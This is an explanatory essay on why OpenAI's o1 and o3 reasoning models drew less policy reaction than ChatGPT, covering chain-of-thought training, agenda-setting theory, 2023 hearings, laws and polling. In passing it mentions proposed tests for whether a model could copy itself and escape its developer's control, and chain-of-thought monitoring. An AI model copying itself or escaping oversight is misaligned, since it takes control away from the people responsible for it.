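# Why OpenAI's o1 and o3 drew less policy reaction than ChatGPT

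## ChatGPT, reasoning models and what counts as a policy reaction

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Over the next year, the US Congress held hearings and drafted bills on AI, the President signed an executive order on it, and the British government hosted an international summit on its risks. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before answering. OpenAI announced a successor, o3, on 20 December 2024 but did not release the full model to the public until April 2025.

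OpenAI's o1 and o3 both made large gains on hard tests. According to the company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved about three quarters of the problems on a selective US school mathematics exam, compared with about an eighth for its standard model. Some specialists thought the step was very important. *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, described it as removing one of the last hard barriers to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Yet o1 and o3 drew far less response from governments than ChatGPT had.

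### How a reasoning model differs from a chatbot of 2022

ChatGPT put a conversational interface on a language model, a program that estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text, adds it, and repeats. Developers first fit such a model to a very large body of text, then use human ratings to adjust it so that it follows a question with a useful answer. The model uses roughly the same amount of computation for each new piece of text, whether the question is about the capital of France or number theory. If it opens with the result, it has therefore done very little computation to reach it. It can do more by writing intermediate steps first, because those steps become part of the text it continues from.

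A simple problem shows how working in steps can correct a quick answer. A driver covers 60 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour and returns along the same road at 60 kilometres an hour. The outward trip takes two hours and the return trip one, so the driver covers 120 kilometres in three hours, an average of 40 kilometres an hour. The quick but wrong answer is 45, halfway between the two speeds. A longer chain of thought can include a check on that answer. At 45 kilometres an hour, the journey would take two hours and forty minutes, which is twenty minutes too short. A chatbot of 2022 might well have solved this problem, because its training text contained many similar ones. Errors were more likely on problems that needed dozens of steps and had no close precedent.

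Partial remedies already existed. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) trace this work to 2022, when Wei and colleagues prompted models to write out their steps. Another method, asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer, raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the gain levelled off before 100 attempts.

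With o1, OpenAI trained the model on its own chains of thought by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In outline, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely to recur. OpenAI published few details of its version. The Chinese company DeepSeek later published more about its own, and the Stanford slides show the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero making 16 attempts at each question during training. The procedure compares each attempt's reward with those of its group:

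advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training adjusts the model towards the right attempts and away from the wrong ones. As training continued, DeepSeek's model became more accurate and its answers became longer.

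OpenAI reported that o1 learned in this way to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. *o1 a technical primer* describes this as implicit search. The model explores possible solutions in the text it writes, without a separate search program like the one in a chess computer.

Longer reasoning uses more test-time compute, the computing power a model uses to answer a question rather than during training. OpenAI published charts showing that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with both training compute and test-time compute. The compute scales were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. Game-playing programs already benefited from test-time compute. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, reached superhuman strength only when it could search ahead during play. o1 introduced a general way to do something similar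 with language. A model's ability now depended partly on how much its user was willing to spend on an answer, which complicated any rule that sorted models by training compute alone, as the 2023 US executive order did.

Ordinary users saw little of this. OpenAI made o1-preview available in ChatGPT on the day of the announcement, but it hid the raw chain of thought and showed a model-written summary instead. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage and keeping the chain free of training pressure so that staff could monitor it. The gains also varied by task. Human raters who compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, the standard model at the time, preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural language tasks. Someone who used ChatGPT mainly to draft letters therefore had little reason to notice a breakthrough.

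### Levels and directions of policy reaction

A policy reaction is what officials do in response to an AI advance. It can occur at three levels: attention, such as hearings and statements; proposals, such as bills and drafts; and binding action, such as laws and orders. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) similarly separates the stage when ideas compete for a place on the agenda from the stage when a government formally adopts one.

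Attention often doesn't lead to policy change. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) studies focusing events, which are sudden, widely noticed events that push an issue onto the political agenda. It gives the example of school shootings in the United States, which get a great deal of attention but seldom change policy, partly because rival campaigners flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Attention is also the easiest level of reaction to count. For epidemics, DeLeo and colleagues used quarterly mentions in the Congressional Record and the *New York Times*. Laws and orders are harder to attribute to an event, because they arrive months or years later and usually have several causes. A fair comparison between ChatGPT and o3 has to cover the same length of time after each release and look for signs that officials had the model in mind.

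Reactions also differ in direction. Restraining reactions put duties or limits on AI developers, while promoting reactions fund, speed up or protect AI development. Both kinds can occur at any level, as these invented examples show.

| Level | Restraining | Promoting |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A hearing on harm that chatbots do to children | A speech on staying ahead of China |
| Proposals | A bill that would require safety tests before release | A bill that would fund public computing centres |
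| Binding action | A law that obliges developers to report accidents | An order that speeds up permits for data centres |

Some measures, such as a ban on selling advanced chips to a rival country, both protect domestic developers and impose a duty on chipmakers.

Counting only restraining reactions could make a change of policy look like no reaction. If officials took o3 as a reason to build data centres faster, they reacted to it, though not in the way they had reacted to ChatGPT. The US government had also favoured promoting AI before ChatGPT. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 AI policy documents that the government had published or collected between 2016 and 2020. The documents referred to ethics remarkably often, but the events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly economic and geopolitical, and most of their concrete proposals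 concerned research money, data, skills and security. Compared with those years, the turn towards restraint in 2023 needs more explanation than a later return to promotion would.

### Why some events move governments

The best-known account of how issues reach the top of a government's agenda is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984 and since updated (Kingdon, 2013). Kingdon describes three largely independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, officials notice some conditions in society and overlook others. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals and discard those that look unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to the people who would vote on them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal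 and a favourable mood coincide, a policy window opens briefly, and people who have been promoting a proposal can get it adopted.

Officials learn of problems through indicators, meaning statistics that track a condition, and through feedback on existing programmes. Kingdon thought that these were often too weak by themselves and that a problem needed "a little push". In the passage DeLeo and colleagues quote from the book, the push can be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol, or a policy maker's personal experience. Personal experience is easy to overlook because people mostly apply the theory to floods and earthquakes, but it is clearly relevant to a chatbot that any senator could try at home.

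Even a strong push may achieve nothing. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Attention moves to another problem before specialists can develop a solution from scratch, so one has to exist already. A summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows*, a collection for campaigners, lists the usual reasons windows close: the problem seems to have been fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, no single proposal emerges, or people conclude that the effort will fail. On this account, a startling AI model could meet with indifference because the push was weak, because nobody had a suitable bill ready, or because those in power did not want one.

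Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) concentrates on the event itself, drawing its evidence from earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Kingdon had used the term "focusing event" loosely, and Birkland gave it a definition that researchers could measure. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular area or community of interest. Policy makers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much effect one will have. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but many other disasters lead to little more than a short period of bad news.

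*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) applies a theory of disasters to the launch of ChatGPT, although a product launch fits that theory awkwardly. The study analysed 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. The launch was sudden, and it suggested harm to recognisable groups, above all people who write for a living. It also reached officials and the public at the same time, because anyone could open the website. An announcement of test scores shares these features to a lesser degree. It is closer to one of Kingdon's indicators, which specialists read first and other people hear about later, if at all.

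Indicators can sometimes have the same effect as an event, so this does not rule out a policy reaction to o1 and o3. DeLeo and colleagues point to the swine flu of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, when case numbers rose so fast that the diseases reached the agenda much as a sudden disaster would. They found that COVID-19 dominated the agendas of Congress and the press although it did not meet the classic definition of a focusing event. A rapid series of test results could in principle have the same effect if officials understood them.

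### Six explanations and what each predicts

The muted response to o1 and o3 has four main explanations, plus two rival explanations that make it look more reasonable. All six are consistent with there being little policy reaction in the autumn and winter of 2024, so evidence from those months alone cannot show which is right. They differ in what they predict for earlier periods, other places and later events.

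The visibility explanation is that late-2024 advances drew little reaction because ordinary users and officials could not see them first-hand. Some evidence links public interest to official interest. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public tweets on AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress, and found that public attention predicted later attention in Congress. This held for discussion of AI in general and of its economic side, but not of its ethics, and Schiff warns that the method gives only limited evidence of cause. If the visibility explanation is right, reactions should follow public access more closely than ability. A free and popular product should draw a reaction even if the technical step is modest, while a powerful model withheld from the public should draw little. Officials should mention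 having used the products that worried them, and o3 should have attracted more notice when it was released in April 2025 than when it was announced the previous December.

Public access may be necessary for a strong reaction, but not sufficient. Rauchfleisch and colleagues note that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E was also open to the public before ChatGPT, yet prompted much less discussion. They suggest this was probably because text matters to more occupations than images do, readers find machine-written text harder to recognise, and Microsoft's backing gave ChatGPT extra weight. The visibility explanation should therefore predict a reaction only where many people can see a change in something they do themselves.

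The election-year explanation is that OpenAI released o1-preview less than eight weeks before the US presidential election of 5 November 2024, when legislators were campaigning and had little time for technical subjects. If so, other technical subjects should also have lost attention in those weeks, and governments with no national campaign that autumn should have responded to o1 more than the US government did. Interest should also have recovered once the new administration had settled in. The explanation is weaker for o3, which OpenAI announced six weeks after the vote, because the transition between presidents distracts Congress less than a campaign does.

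Habituation means that people respond less to each new event of a familiar kind. If it explains the weaker reaction to o1 and o3, the decline should have started well before September 2024 and should appear in many countries, including after launches that the public could try. An unfamiliar kind of event, such as a success by a foreign company or a serious accident, should have interrupted the decline. Disaster research reviewed by DeLeo and colleagues suggests the opposite, that single events tend not to open policy windows, which open as experience of a problem accumulates. On that view, officials should have been better prepared to act on o1 and o3 than on ChatGPT. Habituation is also hard to measure, because total attention can fall when some people leave the debate, even if those who remain care as much as before. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found a similar effect in the tone of the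 ChatGPT debate, which became more critical mainly because sceptics joined late, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

The fourth explanation is that the political coalition had changed, and the people with influence over AI policy in late 2024 wanted faster development and were not interested in new warnings. If so, policy interest should have changed direction more than it declined, with proposals to restrain AI dwindling while proposals to promote it held steady or grew. The timing of these changes should match elections and appointments more closely than model releases. US states and other countries where the coalition did not change should have kept proposing restraints. New evidence of dangerous abilities should have made little difference in Washington until it revealed a threat to something the new coalition valued, such as national security.

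One rival explanation is that officials rightly discounted results that a company had reported about its own product. Silence alone is not enough evidence for this, because officials who never saw the results would also have been silent. If officials did doubt the results, there should be some trace of it in advisers' memos, public remarks or requests for outside tests, and the response should have grown once independent evaluators had confirmed the abilities. Officials should also have been just as slow to react to flattering claims from other companies. Even then, whether they were right to discount the results is a separate question. They would have been right if the results failed to hold up, or if waiting for confirmation did little harm.

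The other rival explanation is that new institutions handled the later models. In November 2023 Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Politicians had dealt with ChatGPT themselves, but o1 and o3 may have gone to staff whose job was to examine them. If so, there should be test reports, briefings and agreements with developers from late 2024, even though there were few hearings. Politicians should have shown more alarm in countries without an institute, and where a government weakened its institute, they should have had to deal with the next advance themselves. In Kingdon's account, however, a policy window can also close when a problem only seems to have been fixed. The existence of an institute might therefore have reassured politicians whether or not it had the staff, access and legal powers to deal with what it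 found.

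## How governments reacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4, November 2022 to December 2023

Before ChatGPT, few members of the US Congress took an interest in AI. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who took over the House AI caucus in 2018, estimated that a typical meeting drew 18 or 20 of the House's 435 members. According to Gulf News, Dragos Tudorache, who co-led work on AI in the European Parliament, found little political momentum when he contacted the caucus in 2020. In June of that year, OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. It could write fluent essays and simple computer code from a short instruction, and specialists considered it a large advance. But OpenAI offered it only to developers who joined a waiting list, and Congress paid it almost no attention.

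Governments were making AI policy before ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and the White House published a non-binding "blueprint" of the rights people should have when software makes decisions about them. Officials had prepared these measures over a long period, and no single model prompted them.

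### The first four months

OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free public website on 30 November 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that it had a million users within about five days. The Swiss bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, a level that TikTok took about nine months to reach and Instagram two and a half years (Cyprus Mail, 2023). UBS used an outside firm's web traffic data, so the figure is approximate.

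Some members of Congress responded within weeks. On 26 January 2023 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, introduced a resolution on AI that he had generated with ChatGPT. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to lawmakers at a private breakfast and gave them a preview of GPT-4. By mid-February several House committees were planning hearings. *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse* (Goba, 2023) quotes Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had gone back to university to study machine learning, as saying "we've all been stunned by ChatGPT". The worries it reports were mostly about privacy, cheating by students and competition with China. Another caucus member, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, spent much of his time assuring colleagues that an army of evil robots was not the main risk.

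Committees in both chambers of the US Congress held hearings on AI on 8 March 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. After the release, warnings about future systems became much more prominent. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes a reply from the DAIR Institute, a research group whose founder, Timnit Gebru, wanted to focus instead on present problems such as bias and misinformation. No government imposed a pause, and the leading laboratories kept training new models.

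Italy took the first binding action. On 30 March its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (D'Emilio and O'Brien, 2023) reported that the order followed a data breach and that the authority was investigating a possible violation of EU data protection rules. OpenAI then cut off its Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 12 April the Garante offered to lift the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by 30 April (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023). The company also had to find a way to keep out children under 13 and run a public information campaign about its use of personal data. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, according to *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023).

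The Italian case shows how quickly a government can act when it already has the legal powers. The Garante could act without a new law or a theory of advanced AI because ChatGPT had handled Italians' personal data since its launch.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Altman first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the hearing began with a recording that sounded like the chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal then revealed that voice-cloning software had read out remarks written by ChatGPT. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness".

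Altman told the senators that government intervention would be critical as models became more powerful. When the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. A model would also have to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would then audit the results.

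Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that the licensing he proposed was for systems closer to artificial general intelligence, "not for what these models are capable of today." Senators who had come to discuss a chatbot were therefore considering a proposal about models that did not yet exist. o1 and o3 were closer than ChatGPT to the systems Altman described.

Other witnesses disagreed about how to regulate AI. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines, and an agency that could recall a product. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with stricter ones for riskier uses, as in the EU's draft law. Hirono pointed out that the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator cannot easily sort it by use.

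Licensing had support from both parties. The law firm Pillsbury listed the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who backed a federal AI agency. Congress did not create one. When Altman next testified, in May 2025, he warned against rules that would slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025).

### From warnings to rules

On 30 May, two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and two of the most cited researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. Politicians could ignore a campaign group more easily than a warning from the people building the systems. In June the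 British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

The White House began with voluntary commitments. On 21 July it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised to let outside experts test their models before release, to protect the models from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. In the Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, organised nine closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums, with executives, researchers, trade unionists and civil rights advocates between 13 September and early December. The forums educated senators, but they were not used to draft legislation and did not lead to a law in 2023.

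President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the rule applied only to models trained with more computation than any then known. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also lists guidance on watermarking and measures on privacy, civil rights and the workforce. To promote AI, the order told agencies to make it easier for AI specialists to get visas and to start a shared computing resource for researchers. Because it was an order and not a law, the next president could revoke it, and did so in January 2025.

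The British summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration's practical result was the creation of the British and American AI safety institutes, which the two governments announced around the same time.

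The European Union produced the only comprehensive law. Its AI Act was already in negotiation when ChatGPT appeared, and the original draft sorted AI systems by use, the approach Montgomery recommended. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, for the reason Hirono gave. Member states had discussed extra rules for such systems before November 2022, but the European Parliament added much more detailed ones in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European AI companies, and the dispute nearly blocked a deal. Under the agreement of 8 December, all developers of general-purpose models had to document them and summarise their training data. Developers of models that posed "systemic risk" also had to test them for dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumed that a model posed such a risk if its training used more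 than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold was a tenth of the American one and low enough to include GPT-4.

The following table gives the number of days between the two OpenAI releases and each event.

| Event in 2023 | Date | Days after ChatGPT | Days after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House and Senate committee hearings on AI | 8 March | 98 | 6 days before |
| Pause letter | 22 March | 112 | 8 |
| Italian order against OpenAI | 30 March | 120 | 16 |
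| Altman's Senate testimony | 16 May | 167 | 63 |
| Extinction-risk statement | 30 May | 181 | 77 |
| Voluntary commitments | 21 July | 233 | 129 |
| First Insight Forum | 13 September | 287 | 183 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October | 334 | 230 |
| Bletchley summit opens | 1 November | 336 | 232 |
| Agreement on the EU AI Act | 8 December | 373 | 269 |

### How far attention rose

The most detailed study of news coverage is *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024). They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India, covering the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842. The researchers describe this as a tenfold increase in their abstract but as more than sixfold in the text,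 which matches the monthly averages.

They extracted 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI and used software to label the type of situation each one described. The word "warning", for example, signals a situation with a speaker and a topic. The share of labels for warnings tripled after the launch, and the proportion of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people then read 400 sentences with danger-related labels, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other gave 31% and 67.5%. The share of these sentences that described a vague threat, with no clear account of what AI might do, roughly doubled.

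Frightening coverage grew mostly because there were more articles overall. Based on the percentages, about 50 articles a month used danger-related language before the launch and about 377 did after it. If the proportion had stayed at 37.7%, the monthly number would still have risen to about 317. Artificial general intelligence appeared in about 1.9% of articles in both periods, though the number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 to 100.

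The study can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of later events. Its second period ended on 31 May 2023, so it includes GPT-4, the pause letter, the Italian order and Altman's testimony, and some of the coverage resulted from political activity rather than prompting it. Language about executives and political leaders also became more common. Ryazanov and colleagues left out sites that required a subscription, such as the *New York Times*. They found their articles through Google, which may favour recent results and so exaggerate the increase, though this is unlikely to account for most of a sixfold rise.

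Official attention rose as well. According to Stanford HAI, the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023. An earlier edition of the index counted 88 federal bills related to AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023. That increase is probably somewhat inflated, because a new Congress began in 2023 and members reintroduce many of the bills that lapse when the previous Congress ends. Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide rose by about three quarters, from 1,247 to 2,175. This was much smaller than the sevenfold rise in congressional witnesses, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

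The strong reaction in 2023 may be the anomaly, and the weak one in late 2024 closer to normal. 2023 was certainly exceptional compared with earlier years. Congress heard 5 witnesses on AI in 2017 and only 18 in 2022, when image generators became widely available. GPT-3 had no visible political effect. Someone who knew only this history would have expected governments to ignore the next technical advance.

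That does not fully explain the response to o1. After 2023, many more officials knew what a language model was, had staff who followed the subject, and had met the heads of the leading companies. They also continued to pay more attention to AI than they had before ChatGPT, since Congress still heard 102 witnesses on it in 2025. Still, the history before ChatGPT shows that a large technical advance alone seldom leads governments to act, so an explanation of why they reacted more to ChatGPT than to o1 has to identify what else was present in 2023.

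### Officials who tried the product

Some legislators saw first-hand what ChatGPT could do. The evening before he testified, Altman spoke to about 60 members of the House at a dinner in the Capitol. According to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023), he demonstrated ChatGPT and answered questions for two and a half hours. On a large screen, he asked it to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, and then a speech introducing the bill. Legislators routinely write bills and speeches, so the audience could judge the results at once. An attendee told the television station KTVZ that the members were "riveted".

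Senators and their staff had also tried generative AI themselves. At the hearing, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee described asking for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks, then questioned Altman about payment for musicians, whose industry is important in her state. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota chaired the committee responsible for elections. She and her staff asked ChatGPT for a post redirecting voters from a crowded polling place, and it gave a made-up address. Hirono's staff generated a speech about abortion rights in her style, and she thought the speech was very good.

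Each senator found a different problem, usually in a subject they already worked on. In Kingdon's terms, ChatGPT gave officials personal experience of problems in many policy areas at once. A higher score on a mathematics exam has no similar connection to music royalties or polling places.

The anecdotes are weaker evidence of cause than they first appear. Blackburn made her request on the weekend before the hearing, while preparing for an event that was already scheduled. A comparison with 2021 is more informative. The New York Times reported that OpenAI sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to show lawmakers its image generator DALL·E that year, when the public could not yet use it. No wave of hearings followed. By the time of the 2023 demonstrations, voters, journalists and the legislators' own children could use the same product at home. This suggests that private demonstrations have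 little effect without public access, although the two products also differed in other ways, so the comparison is not a clean test.

OpenAI also encouraged the attention. By June 2023 Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress. Senators welcomed his calls for regulation, which technology executives usually resist. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, warned that licensing and testing could benefit established companies such as OpenAI. Altman told the senators that OpenAI released models early partly to give institutions time to understand the technology and decide what rules it needed. He said that building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would go badly.

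Regret about social media made the senators more receptive. Blumenthal and Chris Coons of Delaware both said that Congress had failed to regulate it in time, and Graham did not want AI companies to have the legal immunity that social media companies have. The previous week, the full committee had unanimously passed four bills on online child abuse. A chatbot might have had a milder reception at a time when people distrusted technology companies less.

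Public access to ChatGPT did not have the same effect everywhere. Swedes could use it as easily as Americans, but Bruinsma and colleagues found that Swedish politicians said relatively little about it. Of the 74 newspaper opinion articles about AI they collected, published between 2000 and October 2023, academics wrote 31 and politicians wrote 14. The sample is small, and Swedish politicians may have left AI to the European Union, which was already writing a law on it.

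### What ChatGPT caused and what it did not

The early interest in Congress can most safely be credited to ChatGPT. It began before GPT-4's release and the pause letter, and the members Goba interviewed named ChatGPT as the reason. A few of them had seen a preview of GPT-4 in January, but the public had not. ChatGPT also caused the Italian order in the sense that the order was about ChatGPT, though the data breach determined its timing and existing law made it possible.

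GPT-4 and the open letters probably did more to shape what governments talked about. In February, most of the members Goba spoke to worried about the effects of chatbots in ordinary life. In May, Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that someone might use AI "to kill all of us", and Altman described tests for self-copying models. The executive order's reporting rule and the Bletchley summit both concerned models more advanced than those in general use. This focus came from researchers and companies who feared future systems. ChatGPT gave them an audience, and GPT-4, released only three and a half months later, was evidence that the technology was improving fast.

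Much of the speed of governments' reactions came from policy work that predated ChatGPT. The EU would very probably have passed an AI Act without ChatGPT, because the Commission had proposed one 19 months before the launch. ChatGPT mainly affected the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The US executive order drew on the White House's blueprint of October 2022 and on a risk-management framework that a government standards agency had developed under a law older than ChatGPT. The US Congress, which had no comprehensive proposal ready, held the most conspicuous hearings but passed no comprehensive law, as Cairney and Zahariadis's account of policy windows would predict.

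Any comparison with the reasoning models has to allow for these long delays. Altman's hearing came 167 days after the launch of ChatGPT, and the executive order came 334 days after it. The same intervals end on 26 February and 12 August 2025 if counted from the release of o1-preview, and on 5 June and 19 November 2025 if counted from the announcement of o3. A search for reactions to o1 that stopped at the US presidential election would cover only 54 days. Fifty-four days after ChatGPT's launch, on 23 January 2023, Lieu's resolution was still three days away and Altman's testimony almost four months away.

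ChatGPT, too, came out at a bad time to get a reaction from Congress. OpenAI launched it three weeks after the midterm elections of November 2022, when the outgoing Congress had about a month left and control of the House was about to change. Members of the new Congress still took up the subject within weeks of first sitting, so a change of Congress alone does not stop legislators from reacting to an AI release.

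## Public and official attention after the first year, 2024

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, legislators and voters had been hearing about AI advances for almost two years. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all released new models since GPT-4. According to the habituation explanation, people had got used to such news and treated o1 as one more release.

Habituation is a very simple kind of learning. A sudden loud noise makes a person jump but has little effect after many repetitions, while a different noise makes the person jump again. The classic experiments use simple stimuli such as sounds, so applying the idea to members of Congress and new AI models is only an analogy. The analogy is still useful because a weaker response to repeated events is not the same as a loss of interest. People who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains but may care a great deal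 about plans to widen the line.

### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known political theory of fading attention is about problems rather than events. The economist Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that the American public seldom concentrates on one domestic problem for long, even if the problem remains unsolved. He described this pattern as a cycle of five stages.

In the pre-problem stage, the problem already exists and worries specialists, but the public takes little notice. AI before November 2022 fits this stage well. In the second stage, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", dramatic events make the public aware of the problem, and people are confident that society can solve it quickly if it tries. The hearings and warnings of 2023 fit the alarm, and Altman's proposal for a licensing agency, which senators from both parties welcomed, fits the confidence.

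In the third stage, people realise what they would have to give up to solve the problem and who benefits from leaving it unsolved. Signs of this appeared by the end of 2023, when France, Germany and Italy resisted strict rules for general-purpose models. India is a clearer example. In early 2024 its government told technology companies to get official approval before launching new AI models. Entrepreneurs and investors objected, and the government dropped the requirement in less than a month, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

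Interest fades in the fourth stage. Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened by the cost of a solution, and others get bored, while a newer problem enters its second stage. Only the boredom resembles habituation. In the final, post-problem stage, the subject gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. But organisations set up during the excitement keep working, and the problem gets more attention on average than before the cycle began. Such organisations existed for AI by mid-2024. The European Commission had established an AI Office with more than 140 staff, and governments meeting in Seoul that May pledged to add to the British and American safety institutes.

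If AI reached the fourth stage during 2024, o1 came out at a bad time to attract attention. But the theory has no timetable, and Downs expected concern about the environment to last longer than concern about most issues. The cycle applies best to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. AI arguably meets the first two conditions but not the third, because companies keep releasing products that surprise people. Critics have objected that Downs ignored the links between issues, which can raise or suppress attention to each. AI had links to elections, jobs, schools and competition with China, any of which could bring it back into the news.

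Polling on the environment also shows that public support for an issue can last after attention to it falls. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed about a decade of opinion polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution when asked about the biggest problems, but still supported protecting the environment.

### Concern about AI in opinion surveys

Since 2022, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked a national panel of adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. A slightly different version of the question in 2021 referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and briefly explained what they were. The results below come from Pew Research Center (2026).

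| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 percentage points between the surveys of December 2022 and August 2023 and then stopped rising. The changes since 2023 have been one or two points, too small to tell apart from chance even with large samples. Pew surveyed 11,201 adults in 2023, according to Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023), and 3,488 in 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

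The December 2022 survey began 12 days after the launch of ChatGPT, yet concern was almost the same as a year earlier. Concern rose over the next seven and a half months, which included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and Altman's testimony. Some of the public's concern may therefore have been a response to the political reaction rather than a cause of it. Concern also rose outside the United States. An Ipsos survey of several countries, reported in Stanford HAI's *The 2024 AI Index Report* (2024), found that 52% of people were nervous about AI products and services in 2023, 13 points more than in 2022.

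Steady concern is weak evidence that people had got used to AI. If they had, concern might have fallen back towards the 38% of 2022, and it did not. Pew's question also measures how people feel when asked about AI, so it cannot distinguish someone who worries about it every day from someone who had not thought about it for months.

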